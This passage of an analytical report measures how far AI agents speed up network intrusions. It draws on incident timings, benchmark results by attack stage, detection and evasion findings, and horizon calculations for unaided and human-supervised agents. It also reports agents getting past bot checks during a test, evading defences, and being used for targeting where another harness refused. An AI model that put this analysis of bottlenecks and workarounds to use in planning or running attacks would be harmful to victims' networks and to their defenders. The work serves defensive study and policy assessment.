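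All three ratios are minimums, because the attack took less than 10 hours. Only the middle row compares calendar time with calendar time, so it is the one that shows defenders how much warning time they have lost. The other two compare human labour with elapsed time, which shows how much work the attacker avoided. Unit 42 likens the attack to a coordinated effort by "multiple red teams", which would support using the last row, but the team sizes in that row are invented.

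None of the ratios measures the speed of a single agent, either. Cornelißen lists five kinds of agent, one of which ran in several copies. If five agents had worked the whole time and done 80 hours of human work in 10 hours, each would have been only 1.6 times as fast as a person.

Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, described what appears to be the same case at a media briefing. CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* reports his estimate that the work would have taken at least 10 days without AI. Ten working days are two calendar weeks, so the two estimates may be the same. If Rubin meant calendar days, the middle ratio drops from 34 to 24. CyberScoop also reports that the attacker exploited 50 applications and other weaknesses, which differs from using 50 techniques. Outsiders can't check the count because the published post maps only some of the techniques.

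Two weeks is a reasonable length for a red-team job, but criminals can be much quicker. In the ransomware attack that Sophos tracked, people working without AI needed less than 17 hours. The agents would be less than twice as fast as those attackers. The two attacks had different victims and aims, so this ratio is unreliable, as are the larger ones.

Unit 42's post first called the incident a ransomware attack. On 3 September, a day after publication, the company changed this to "ransom attack" and added a note that the incident had been an intrusion and not ransomware. Several news outlets kept "ransomware" in their headlines. Cornelißen compared the versions of the post and found one other substantive change, to the description of how the attacker got in. Both time figures stayed the same. However, the post contains no evidence that anyone encrypted anything, so the 10 hours doesn't measure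 the length of a complete ransomware attack.

Unit 42 reports its own evidence that AI was used: simultaneous calls to several AI models, structured notes used to pass information between agents, and scripts that it judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. Cornelißen also argues that the evidence for AI is thin because it rests on what the extortionist said during negotiations, which is too harsh given these findings. However, Unit 42 hasn't named the models or given a time for any individual step.

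### Short bursts and long pauses

In November, Unit 42 published a larger set of cases. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers used agents with standard hacking tools. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than ten such campaigns between July and September. In each, the attackers first took control of a vulnerable web application and then handed control to an agent.

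One agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 different commands, or one every 10 or 11 seconds. If the two days were a full 48 hours, it was idle 95% of the time. Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands. At the first agent's pace, 8,000 commands would take about 23 hours, so this campaign was probably mostly idle too.

Faisal gives a median gap of 23.9 seconds between commands while a human was in control. At that pace, a person would need 117 hours for the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face, compared with the agent's 108. A person working eight hours a day would take 15 days. This rough calculation suggests that the agent saved time mostly by never stopping, though a median can hide long gaps and an "action" may not be the same as a "command". The agents in Unit 42's November cases worked faster while they were active but then sat idle.

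### Is AI making attackers faster?

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017 (not the Hutchins of the kill chain paper), thinks the security industry has exaggerated the speed of AI-driven intrusions. His essay *Machine Speed is a lie*, on his MalwareTech blog, gives three main reasons.

Breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the trend can be explained without AI. But CrowdStrike's series for criminals shows only one fall before that date, and every later fall was larger in percentage terms, so the early data don't rule out AI as a cause of the later acceleration.

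Hutchins also points out that automated attacks are decades old. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled its victims every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. No AI agent comes close to that speed, because language models are slow compared with ordinary programs. But a worm repeats one fixed sequence on machines that share the same flaw. JadePuffer's agent changed its method after an error its operator may not have foreseen, and Unit 42's agents had to work out which stolen password opened which system.

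Hutchins would reply that most networks don't require such flexibility. He believes the usual routes from a first foothold to full control vary so little that a simple script could follow them. He thinks criminals haven't written the script because they already succeed often enough by hand and can buy whatever else they need as a service. If he is right, speed alone gives them little reason to switch to AI. But the same argument implies that they would automate if it became easy enough, and an agent spares them the work of writing and maintaining the script.

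Hutchins estimates that each attempt by Claude Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated company network cost $2,500 to $12,500, and that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000. He writes that an attacker could hire several people for that amount. His estimate is probably too high. AISI paid about $85 for runs of the same length with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and although Mythos Preview costs more per token, it is unlikely to cost 30 times as much. The success rate he used is also out of date, since Opus 5 completed the network in eight of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview.

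The best evidence on whether criminals are switching to AI agents comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On 24 November 2026 it published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post on attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", which is software built for red teams to run AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors. The agency attributes the falling cost of these attacks to free frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for later work by agents or people.

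The NCSC agrees with Hutchins on novelty. It found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The frameworks are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily, at least until someone builds quieter ones.

The NCSC's report counts against Hutchins's claim that AI-automated attacks were extremely rare and that attackers weren't adopting AI at scale. The claim may have been accurate when he made it, some time after AISI's evaluation in April, but the NCSC now describes a change that began in September. The report doesn't give the number of AI-run attacks or their share of the total, and a marked rise from a very low level could still leave them a small minority. Some of the increase may also come from investigators getting better at recognising the traces that agents leave.

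Three weeks earlier, on 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts hadn't yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws that software makers were finding. Both reports can be correct, because if existing criminals replace manual work with agents, AI-assisted attacks become more common without any change in the total number of attacks.

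The NCSC also considers the frameworks faster than attackers who don't use them, but it publishes no timings. Its assessment supports the claim that AI speeds up parts of an attack, but doesn't show by how much or whether whole intrusions have become shorter.

### Supervision and speed

The cases don't support the idea that an intrusion gets faster as humans withdraw from it.

| Case | Human role while the attack ran | Calendar time |
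|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | None, by the victim's account | 4.5 days |
| JadePuffer | None that Sysdig observed | Unpublished |
| GTG-1002 | Four to six decisions per campaign | Unpublished |
| Sygnia's case | One attacker, with an unclear role | 72 hours |
| Unit 42's September case | Setting goals, choosing paths, restarting blocked tasks | Under 10 hours |

The Hugging Face figure is longer than the one for Unit 42's case partly because its timing starts earlier and includes about two days that the agent spent outside Hugging Face's systems. The time inside was still about 60 hours, six times as long as Unit 42's attacker needed.

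Human direction may have caused the difference. Most of what the agent did at Hugging Face failed, and a person who noticed a dead end could have redirected it. The attacker in Unit 42's case steered the agent this way. Regular human reviews also divide an intrusion into shorter tasks, so the agent has less to get right on its own.

It is just as possible that Unit 42's victim was easier to attack. The passwords in its program code opened one system after another, and nothing comparable is known about the route into Hugging Face. The attackers also used different models and had different goals. Publication also biases the sample, because a security company is more likely to write about a customer that lost control of its network in 10 hours than about one whose attacker needed three weeks. Only three cases can be compared, because the total times for JadePuffer and GTG-1002 are missing.

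Evaluators could separate these explanations by running the same model on the same cyber range with and without a human who reviews its progress every hour. Any difference in time would then come only from the supervision and chance.

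## Which stages of an intrusion still hold AI agents back?

AI agents have improved least at staying undetected. In tests by the security company Irregular during 2026, OpenAI's models went from 72% to 100% success at finding and exploiting flaws, while their success at avoiding detection stayed at a little over half. Agents are also worse at joining steps into a whole attack than at carrying out each step, though that gap is closing quickly.

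A bottleneck is a stage that takes so long or fails so often that improving the other stages changes little. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, including 60 spent building tools. If an agent did everything else instantly, the attack would still take 60 hours. Failure rates matter because an attack succeeds only if every stage does. An agent with a 90% chance at each of six stages and a 10% chance at a seventh completes the attack about 5% of the time. Raising the six strong stages to 100% increases that only to 10%, but raising the weak stage to 90% increases it to 48%.

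A stage of an intrusion can take people a lot of effort but be easy for an agent, or the reverse. Evidence about human effort therefore shows where AI could save attackers the most work, but we need evidence about agents' failures to see where AI can't yet replace people.

### Google DeepMind's method

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They estimated which stages require the most resources from attackers, then gave a model challenges that tested the skills needed for those stages.

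To estimate the costs, ten of Google's offensive security experts studied 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, and estimated how many days a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers converted the days into money at $500,000 a year and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

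| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they appear to be averages over all 13 attacks. Weaponization, the preparation of attack tools, cost $206,700 on average, or about five months of one expert's time. Some of the averages depend heavily on a single attack. Excluding SolarWinds lowers the average cost of actions on objectives from $525,000 to $16,500. That stage also covers almost everything an intruder does inside the network, so we can't tell from the survey whether lateral movement, for example, is expensive.

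In results that are now dated, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges from Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), with a limit of 30 commands per challenge. It solved 40% of the challenges on operational security (avoiding discovery and attribution), 30% on malware development, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. It often got the details of a command wrong or kept trying small variations of an idea that had already failed.

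Irregular's own test series is the closest thing to an update, since it still uses the same types of challenge. Since 2025, exploiting flaws has gone from Gemini's weakest skill to one of the strongest for leading models, while avoiding detection has gone from best to worst.

### What attackers ask AI to do

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and labelled each account's activity with ATT&CK techniques. Of these accounts, 69% had used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement. Attackers therefore wanted the most help with the kind of work that DeepMind's experts had found most expensive.

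The 6.5% is poor evidence that Claude was bad at lateral movement. Someone who writes malware for sale never enters a network, and an attacker who fails to get into a network can't move through it. If only one in ten of the account holders ever got into a network, the 54 would be about 65% of those who could have used Claude for lateral movement. Claude may also have refused some requests, and Anthropic may have banned some accounts before their attacks reached this stage. Other attackers may have moved laterally with tools that Anthropic can't see. The sample also isn't random, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to label.

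The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The rating combines the attacker's profile, Claude's contribution and the actual or potential harm, so a higher rating does not mean that an attack succeeded. Anthropic accepts that better detection may explain some of the rise. But requests also shifted towards work inside networks. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks for user accounts to take over, became 8.9% more common, while capability development became 12% less common.

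Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for all accounts, partly because the scoring gives lateral movement a high weight. The number of techniques an account used is an even weaker measure of danger. GTG-1002, the espionage group that ran much of its campaign through Claude, got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts had used more. The group stood out because its agents joined the techniques together.

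### Ten professionals and an AI on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten security professionals with several existing agents and ARTEMIS, a system built by the Stanford-led team in which a supervising model directs a changing number of helpers. All of them looked for flaws in a large university's computer science network, which has about 8,000 machines. Each participant's score added up the technical difficulty and severity of the flaws they found.

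| Participant | Score | Share of reports that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 111.4 | 100% |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 95.2 | 82% |
| Second-best professional | 90.0 | 100% |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 53.2 | 55% |
| Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, with GPT-5 | 38.6 | 57% |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 25.4 | 100% |

ARTEMIS with the mix of models beat nine of the ten professionals at $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 the researchers give for a professional tester. The GPT-5 version beat five of them at $18 an hour. Over the ten hours that counted, it spent about $180 on six valid findings, or $30 per finding. The professionals each received a flat $2,000 and averaged about seven valid findings, or about $290 per finding. The agent's figure leaves out the labor of sorting its six valid reports from five false ones and of the researcher who watched it the whole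 time.

ARTEMIS had two main weaknesses, false reports and graphical interfaces. It once took a redirect to a login page for a successful login, a mistake that a person looking at the screen wouldn't make. Eight professionals found a way to take over Windows machines through a remote-control web page, but ARTEMIS, which works with typed commands, reported minor faults in the page and moved on. Typed commands did help it with one old server whose page modern browsers wouldn't load. The professionals gave up on that server, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

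The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. This suggests that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising where a flaw might be than exploiting it. The test did not measure stealth, because the university's staff knew about it and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

All the models date from 2025, and newer ones probably have less trouble with screens. According to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, GPT-5.4 scored 75%, above human performance, on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen. OSWorld isn't a hacking test, though, and METR found far shorter task horizons for screen-based work. It is harder to tell whether newer models make fewer false reports, because tests that count only verified successes don't record false ones.

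### Single steps and whole attacks

GPT-5.5 averaged 100% on network attacks and 92% on finding and exploiting flaws when Irregular gave it single tasks with a clear scope. It did much worse in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which gave it little more than an address to start from. There it exploited 16.1% of the known flaws in 15 real web applications and completed 31.7% of the tasks in eight simulated company networks, and no other system tested did better.

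GPT-5.5's success rate doubled to 33.0% when the researchers told it the location and type of the web flaws, and rose to 46.3% with details of the weaknesses in the networks. The limited budget also lowered the scores. Each attempt could last at most two hours, and at most 150 steps for a web application or 500 for a network. With a much larger budget, the same model sometimes took over AISI's whole company network.

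Agents in the simulated networks often failed because of poor judgement. Of the 156 machines, 113 played no part in the intended attack, and agents wasted many steps on machines with nothing to exploit. In one network, an attacker had to take over the company's internal wiki, search it for passwords and use them to reach the next system. Agents took over the wiki but never searched it properly. An agent designed for security testing also failed at this step.

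Irregular measures the same ability with its multi-stage scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* adds two models to the company's published results for GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Network attack | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion | Multi-stage scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% | None completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% | – |
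| GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | 98% | 91% | 56% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later report | 94% | 85% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice because Irregular published new figures for it alongside those for GPT-6 Astra. Its single-task scores differ by four to six percentage points between the two reports, so differences of that size between models mean little. The rise in multi-stage success from 0% to 59% is far too large to be noise. In the earlier failures, Irregular saw GPT-5.3 Codex lose track of its work between stages and fail to adapt when an assumption proved wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol still had trouble with long chains of reasoning and with decisions it had to make quickly.

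An attacker doesn't need an agent that can do everything. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that models change the economics of an attack as soon as they reliably speed up its hardest steps, because people can do the rest. A stage that an agent can't complete alone may take a human partner only a few minutes.

### Verdicts by stage

These verdicts apply to the best models of late 2026, working without human help.

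| Stage | Still a bottleneck? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Partly | Moderate |
| Entry | Only against well-protected systems | Strong |
| Privilege escalation | Probably not on ordinary systems | Weak |
| Lateral movement | Not in unguarded networks | Strong |
| Staying undetected | Yes | Moderate |
| Industrial systems | Unclear | Weak |
| Causing damage | No | Moderate |
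| Getting paid | Probably | Weak |

### Reconnaissance and entry

Agents are good at following up many leads. ARTEMIS ran up to eight helpers at once and assigned one to anything interesting, while one of the professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. Agents are worse at finding flaws that take more steps to reach. In AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions away from an application's front page, but only 11% of those six away.

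Nobody tells the model where to look in FrontierCyber, Irregular's benchmark of real software and devices, so GPT-6 Astra's gains on it suggest that this weakness has since lessened. But most of the challenges involve a single system, so they don't test whether an agent can pick the right machine out of hundreds.

How well the target is protected now matters more for entry than the agent's skill. Defenders may have little time to patch. In one test of GPT-5.6 Sol, a program's developers had added a fix to their public code 55 minutes before the test began. The model found the change, worked out that the installed version still had the flaw, and exploited it within five hours of the fix appearing. The release containing the fix came out four days later, so ordinary users couldn't have patched in time.

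Well-protected targets still hold AI agents back, as Irregular's tests showed. GPT-6 Astra exploited a common web browser, but the test had switched off a layer of protection that is normally on, and a real attack would have needed another flaw to get past it. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, but there were only seven, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. That is too few for a firm conclusion, because a model that could solve a third of all challenges at that level would still fail all of seven randomly chosen ones about 6% of the time.

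Irregular's labels for difficulty are only predictions, too. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges and 30% of the "medium" ones.

Hardened systems mainly hold back attackers who need a particular target. Many attackers also get in by deceiving people, and AgentCyberRange doesn't test phishing or other social engineering.

### Moving through the network

None of these tests reports a separate success rate for privilege escalation, so the assessment here is based on individual cases. In one of AgentCyberRange's networks, GPT-5.5 gained full control of two machines in a row after entering each with limited rights. GPT-5.6 Sol found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database that let someone with a read-only account run commands with the database server's rights. By Irregular's estimate, finding and exploiting the flaw would typically take an experienced practitioner several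 days.

Lateral movement was a clear bottleneck not long ago. Anthropic describes joint research with Carnegie Mellon University in which models tried to take over ten test networks of 25 to 50 machines. The models failed almost completely on their own. With Incalmo, a toolkit that turned a model's plans into exact commands, they took over five networks fully and four partly.

Newer agents no longer need the translation. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on several training networks without any script. It completed one built around Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts, in 77 minutes. This partly fills a gap in AgentCyberRange, which has no Windows domains or cloud accounts. On a larger network of 15 machines, the agent got 52% of the flags. Opus 5's takeovers of AISI's company network also suggest that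 newer agents can work without the translation. All these networks were unguarded.

### Staying undetected

Irregular's evasion tasks require a model to do something that security software is monitoring for. The success rate has stayed between 51% and 56% since GPT-5.3 Codex, while the other scores approached or reached 100%. GPT-6 Astra never solved two of the 22 single tasks, and both must have been evasion tasks because it averaged 100% in the other two categories. An average of about half may therefore include some tasks that a model always passes and others that it never does.

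In AgentCyberRange, agents recovered when antivirus software removed their tools, but they repeatedly set off honeypots (decoy systems meant to reveal intruders) and left warnings in the logs. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* can't yet show whether newer models are better at avoiding detection, because it mentions detection only as something future challenges could add.

In tests, active defenders had the largest effect on AI attackers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put AI defenders into some of the same networks, where they could fix weaknesses, watch for intruders and respond. The attacker's success rate fell from 41–100% in unguarded networks to 0–55% in defended ones. In a simulated military network, the attacker took all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. In a company network, a defender slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier pace, and the attacker took 45% fewer machines.

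A defender also has to respond well. In that company network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times as fast as the larger one, but it then failed to change passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

These results overstate how much the need for stealth holds agents back, because the defenders also repaired weaknesses, which would stop even an undetected intruder. Some tests lasted only 60 minutes, so a slower attacker might have succeeded later. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also have a commercial interest, since most of them work for Alias Robotics, a security company, and the others work for the company that supplied the military and corporate networks.

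Detection matters more the longer an attacker needs to stay. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of noticing an intruder in any given week. An extortionist who finishes within a week has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, but a spy who stays 17 weeks, about the median for espionage in Mandiant's cases, has only a 42% chance. A defence can also work without detecting anyone, as the rule against unreviewed changes did in Unit 42's ten-hour case.

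### Industrial systems

A model has completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, but only in three of ten attempts. Alias Robotics' *Case Studies* describes an agent that completed 32 of 34 challenges in a 2025 industrial security competition and briefly held first place. This is the company's own account, and the challenges were separate puzzles. Neither result shows whether an agent could do lasting damage at a working plant, which would also depend on the physical process and on safety systems that don't run through the network.

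### Money, damage and supplies

Destroying data is easy for an agent that already has administrator rights, as the JadePuffer case showed. The same agent failed at extortion because it didn't keep the decryption key. A competent extortionist has to prove that the data is recoverable, agree on a price, receive the money and make it spendable. None of the tests described here measures whether an agent can do these things.

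If people have to do the negotiating, that limits how many victims a group can handle. Suppose each negotiation takes ten hours of human work, and a group has five negotiators who each work 40 hours a week. The group can handle 20 victims a week, even if its agents break into 200 networks. Faster hacking would then let the group choose richer victims, but not extort more of them. This limit doesn't apply to attackers who only want to cause damage, because they don't need to negotiate.

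Attackers also need servers, accounts and internet addresses. A human set these up for JadePuffer, but agents can now do some of this work. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six outside internet services during an AISI test and got past four checks meant to keep out bots. Security monitoring flagged the activity, and AISI stopped the runs.

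The last requirement is a model that will cooperate. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 of the AgentCyberRange trials, and Liu and colleagues excluded those trials from its success rate. Refusals depend heavily on the software around the model. Claude Code refused the university test outright, but Lin and colleagues saw no refusals from ARTEMIS running on the same model. Attackers can also use open models without a developer's permission, and AISI estimates that these are four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

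## What task horizon would each kind of intrusion require?

An attacker willing to accept any exposed server could use an AI agent with a 50% task horizon of about five minutes. To take over a small, unguarded company network without human help, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 15 hours for a 20% chance of success, and about 160 hours for an 80% chance. Nobody has the data to calculate a figure for long espionage campaigns or for supply-chain and industrial attacks.

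These figures depend on the longest task in each attack that can't be split and on how reliable the attacker needs the agent to be, not on dwell time or total workload. The formulas are simple and some assumptions are doubtful, so any figure could be several times too high or too low.

### Why the longest task matters most

Waiting takes no skill, and much of the work in an intrusion is made up of separate jobs, like METR's thousand one-hour mathematics problems. An agent that can search one machine can search 200, and failing on one doesn't affect the others. But if an agent loses track halfway through a task that can't be split, it gets nothing.

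Work is hard to split into separate tasks when half-finished results are hard to check, or when later steps depend on remembering what has already failed. A stolen password either works or doesn't, so testing it is a clear point to end one task and start another. But a wrong theory about which of several thousand accounts leads to the administrator can go unnoticed for hours.

Investigators don't publish how long these pieces take. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the US policy institute IAPS, says only that human operators spend hours or days on the steps of an operation. AISI's simulated company network allows a rough estimate. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the 32 steps of the attack on it form nine milestones. At AISI's higher estimate of 20 human hours for the whole attack, a milestone takes 2.2 hours on average, so the longest must take at least that long.

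The longest task sets only a minimum for the required horizon, however. An agent that can complete that task may still fail if it has to get many others right too.

### What greater reliability costs

If b, the slope of METR's success curve, is 0.6 per doubling of task length, an agent's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, its 99% horizon is about 1/200 of it, and its 10% horizon is about 13 times as long. An attacker who needs a one-hour job to work only one time in ten can therefore use an agent with a 50% horizon of five minutes. Peters estimated that the best models of mid-2025 already had a 50% horizon of six minutes.

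The slope is uncertain. One fit in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) uses the same slope for every model and corrects for noise in the human times. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.58. METR's standard fit gives about 12 hours and 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.41. With a slope of 0.41, the 99% horizon would be less than 1/2,000 of the 50% horizon.

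Failures on very easy tasks explain part of the difference. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. The curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled. The slope is also unlikely to be constant, since Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes.

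Different curves also fit the same data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. He withdrew this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change with task length. A shape value of 1 means a constant rate, and Hamilton's values for AI models clustered around 0.6.

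For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the three curves give these horizons:

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, slope 0.6 | Weibull curve, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 37 seconds |

The curves differ by a factor of about two at 80% reliability and about 17 at 99%. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", and Kwa and colleagues say they couldn't confidently measure even a 95% horizon with their data. We therefore can't yet convert a claim that some attack requires 99% reliability into a horizon in hours.

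The choice of target also matters. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted online, distinguishes a task of average difficulty for its length from one picked at random. A reply from METR compares the 80% horizons for what is probably Claude Opus 4.5. The reanalysis gives 110 minutes for the average task and 5 minutes for the random one, while METR's own method gives 42 minutes. The random-task figure is more relevant to a spy, who can't switch to an easier target.

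### Seven stages, five attempts

An attack with seven stages, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds 21% of the time (0.8^7). For the whole attack to succeed 80% of the time, each stage would have to succeed about 97% of the time. At a slope of 0.6, 97% success per stage requires a 50% horizon 53 times as long as a stage, while 80% requires one five times as long.

Persistence is an alternative to reliability. Five independent attempts at the 21% attack give a 69% chance of at least one success:

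1 − (1 − 0.21)⁵ = 0.69

This assumes that failure costs nothing. Suppose instead that each failed attempt has a 30% chance of ending the campaign, for example because the defenders find the way in and close it. The attacker reaches the second attempt only if the first fails and the campaign survives, which has a probability of 0.79 × 0.7 = 0.55. Adding up the five attempts gives

0.21 × (1 + 0.55 + 0.55² + 0.55³ + 0.55⁴) ≈ 0.45

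The chance of success drops from 69% to about 45%. Even unlimited attempts would raise it only to 47%, so an attacker in this position gains more from a better agent than from more attempts.

Both calculations treat the stages as independent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also multiplies stage probabilities and states that this neglects correlation between stages. Multiplying is correct if each 80% is the chance of success given that all earlier stages have succeeded, but separate tests of each skill don't measure that. Networks that are weak at one stage tend to be weak at the others. In the extreme case, every stage succeeds on the same 80% of networks and fails on the rest, so the whole attack succeeds 80% of the time rather than the 21% that multiplying gives.

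Correlation has the opposite effect on retries. If METR's runs were independent, Nguyen and Fithian would expect about 60% of the sets of repeated runs to be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that the formula for independent retries gives an upper limit when runs share hidden conditions, such as the difficulty of the task.

For example, an attack might work 85% of the time on one network in five and 5% of the time on the others. Its average success rate is still 21%, but five attempts on the same network have only a 38% chance of succeeding at least once. Five attempts on five unrelated networks would still have a 69% chance, so switching targets helps here as it does with exploits.

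### A person who checks the work

A human reviewer can help by splitting a long task into shorter ones and by catching a failure before the agent builds on it. Catching failures probably matters more. Under Ord's constant failure rate, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, even if the work is split into two tasks. The odds improve only if the reviewer notices after the first day that the work is wrong and has it redone.

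AISI's company network shows how large the benefit could be. Suppose each of its nine milestones takes a human 2.2 hours, the agent's success at each is independent of the others, and the slope is 0.6. Suppose also that a reviewer checks each milestone and lets the agent retry it once if it fails.

| Chance of taking the whole network | 50% horizon needed, agent alone | 50% horizon needed, with reviewer |
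|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 50% | 41 hours | 7 hours |
| 80% | 157 hours | 16 hours |

The reviewer cuts the horizon an attacker needs for an 80% chance of success by a factor of ten. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, horizons take about 16 months to grow tenfold. The actual reduction would be smaller if the agent could never complete some milestones, because repeating them wouldn't help unless the reviewer changed the plan.

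The middle column passes one rough check against AISI's test results. In spring 2026 the best models had an 80% horizon of about 14 hours on hacking tasks, which means a 50% horizon of about 70 hours at this slope. With that horizon, the formula predicts that an unaided agent would take over the network 64% of the time. In AISI's tests, the later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The agreement may be partly luck, since there were few attempts and the token budgets differed.

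Splitting a task may also help without any checks. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, an open model, chains of simple multiplications and additions. In 800 runs with 24 steps, the model got all 24 right 697 times. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right only 573 times. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These are small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to hacking, but the result is a reason to give an agent a short, fresh assignment.

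### How skilled must the reviewer be?

Two studies from RAND, a research institute, suggest that someone with almost no hacking knowledge can now run an agent successfully against undefended targets.

The earlier study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial with 157 people, half of whom could use AI chatbots from 2025. On the easiest of three attack chains, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants. Most of the estimated benefits weren't statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

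Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the earlier trial had eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the human mainly dealt with processes that had hung.

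RAND's agent study tested instructions that a novice could type, but it didn't test how well novices supervise agents. Each challenge had a definite answer, so nobody had to judge whether a result was valuable or a plan was failing. The targets were also passive. One model saved time by using progress that a different model had left on the target, so at least one result came from a shorter task than intended. Real attackers could benefit in the same way if a victim has cleaned up an earlier intrusion badly.

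AI agents seem to need a more skilled supervisor for harder work. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 didn't. Experienced teams gained a lot from agents, while less skilled teams had weaker outcomes. The teams with agents may have differed from the others in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

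A person can help an agent by choosing its target, which takes little time. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reports on a study in which agents did well with clear human direction. Without a set target, their success rate fell sharply and each successful breach cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. Some agents scattered their effort, and others kept trying variations of a method that had failed. A supervisor needs no hacking knowledge to restart a hung process, but needs some experience to recognise a dead end.

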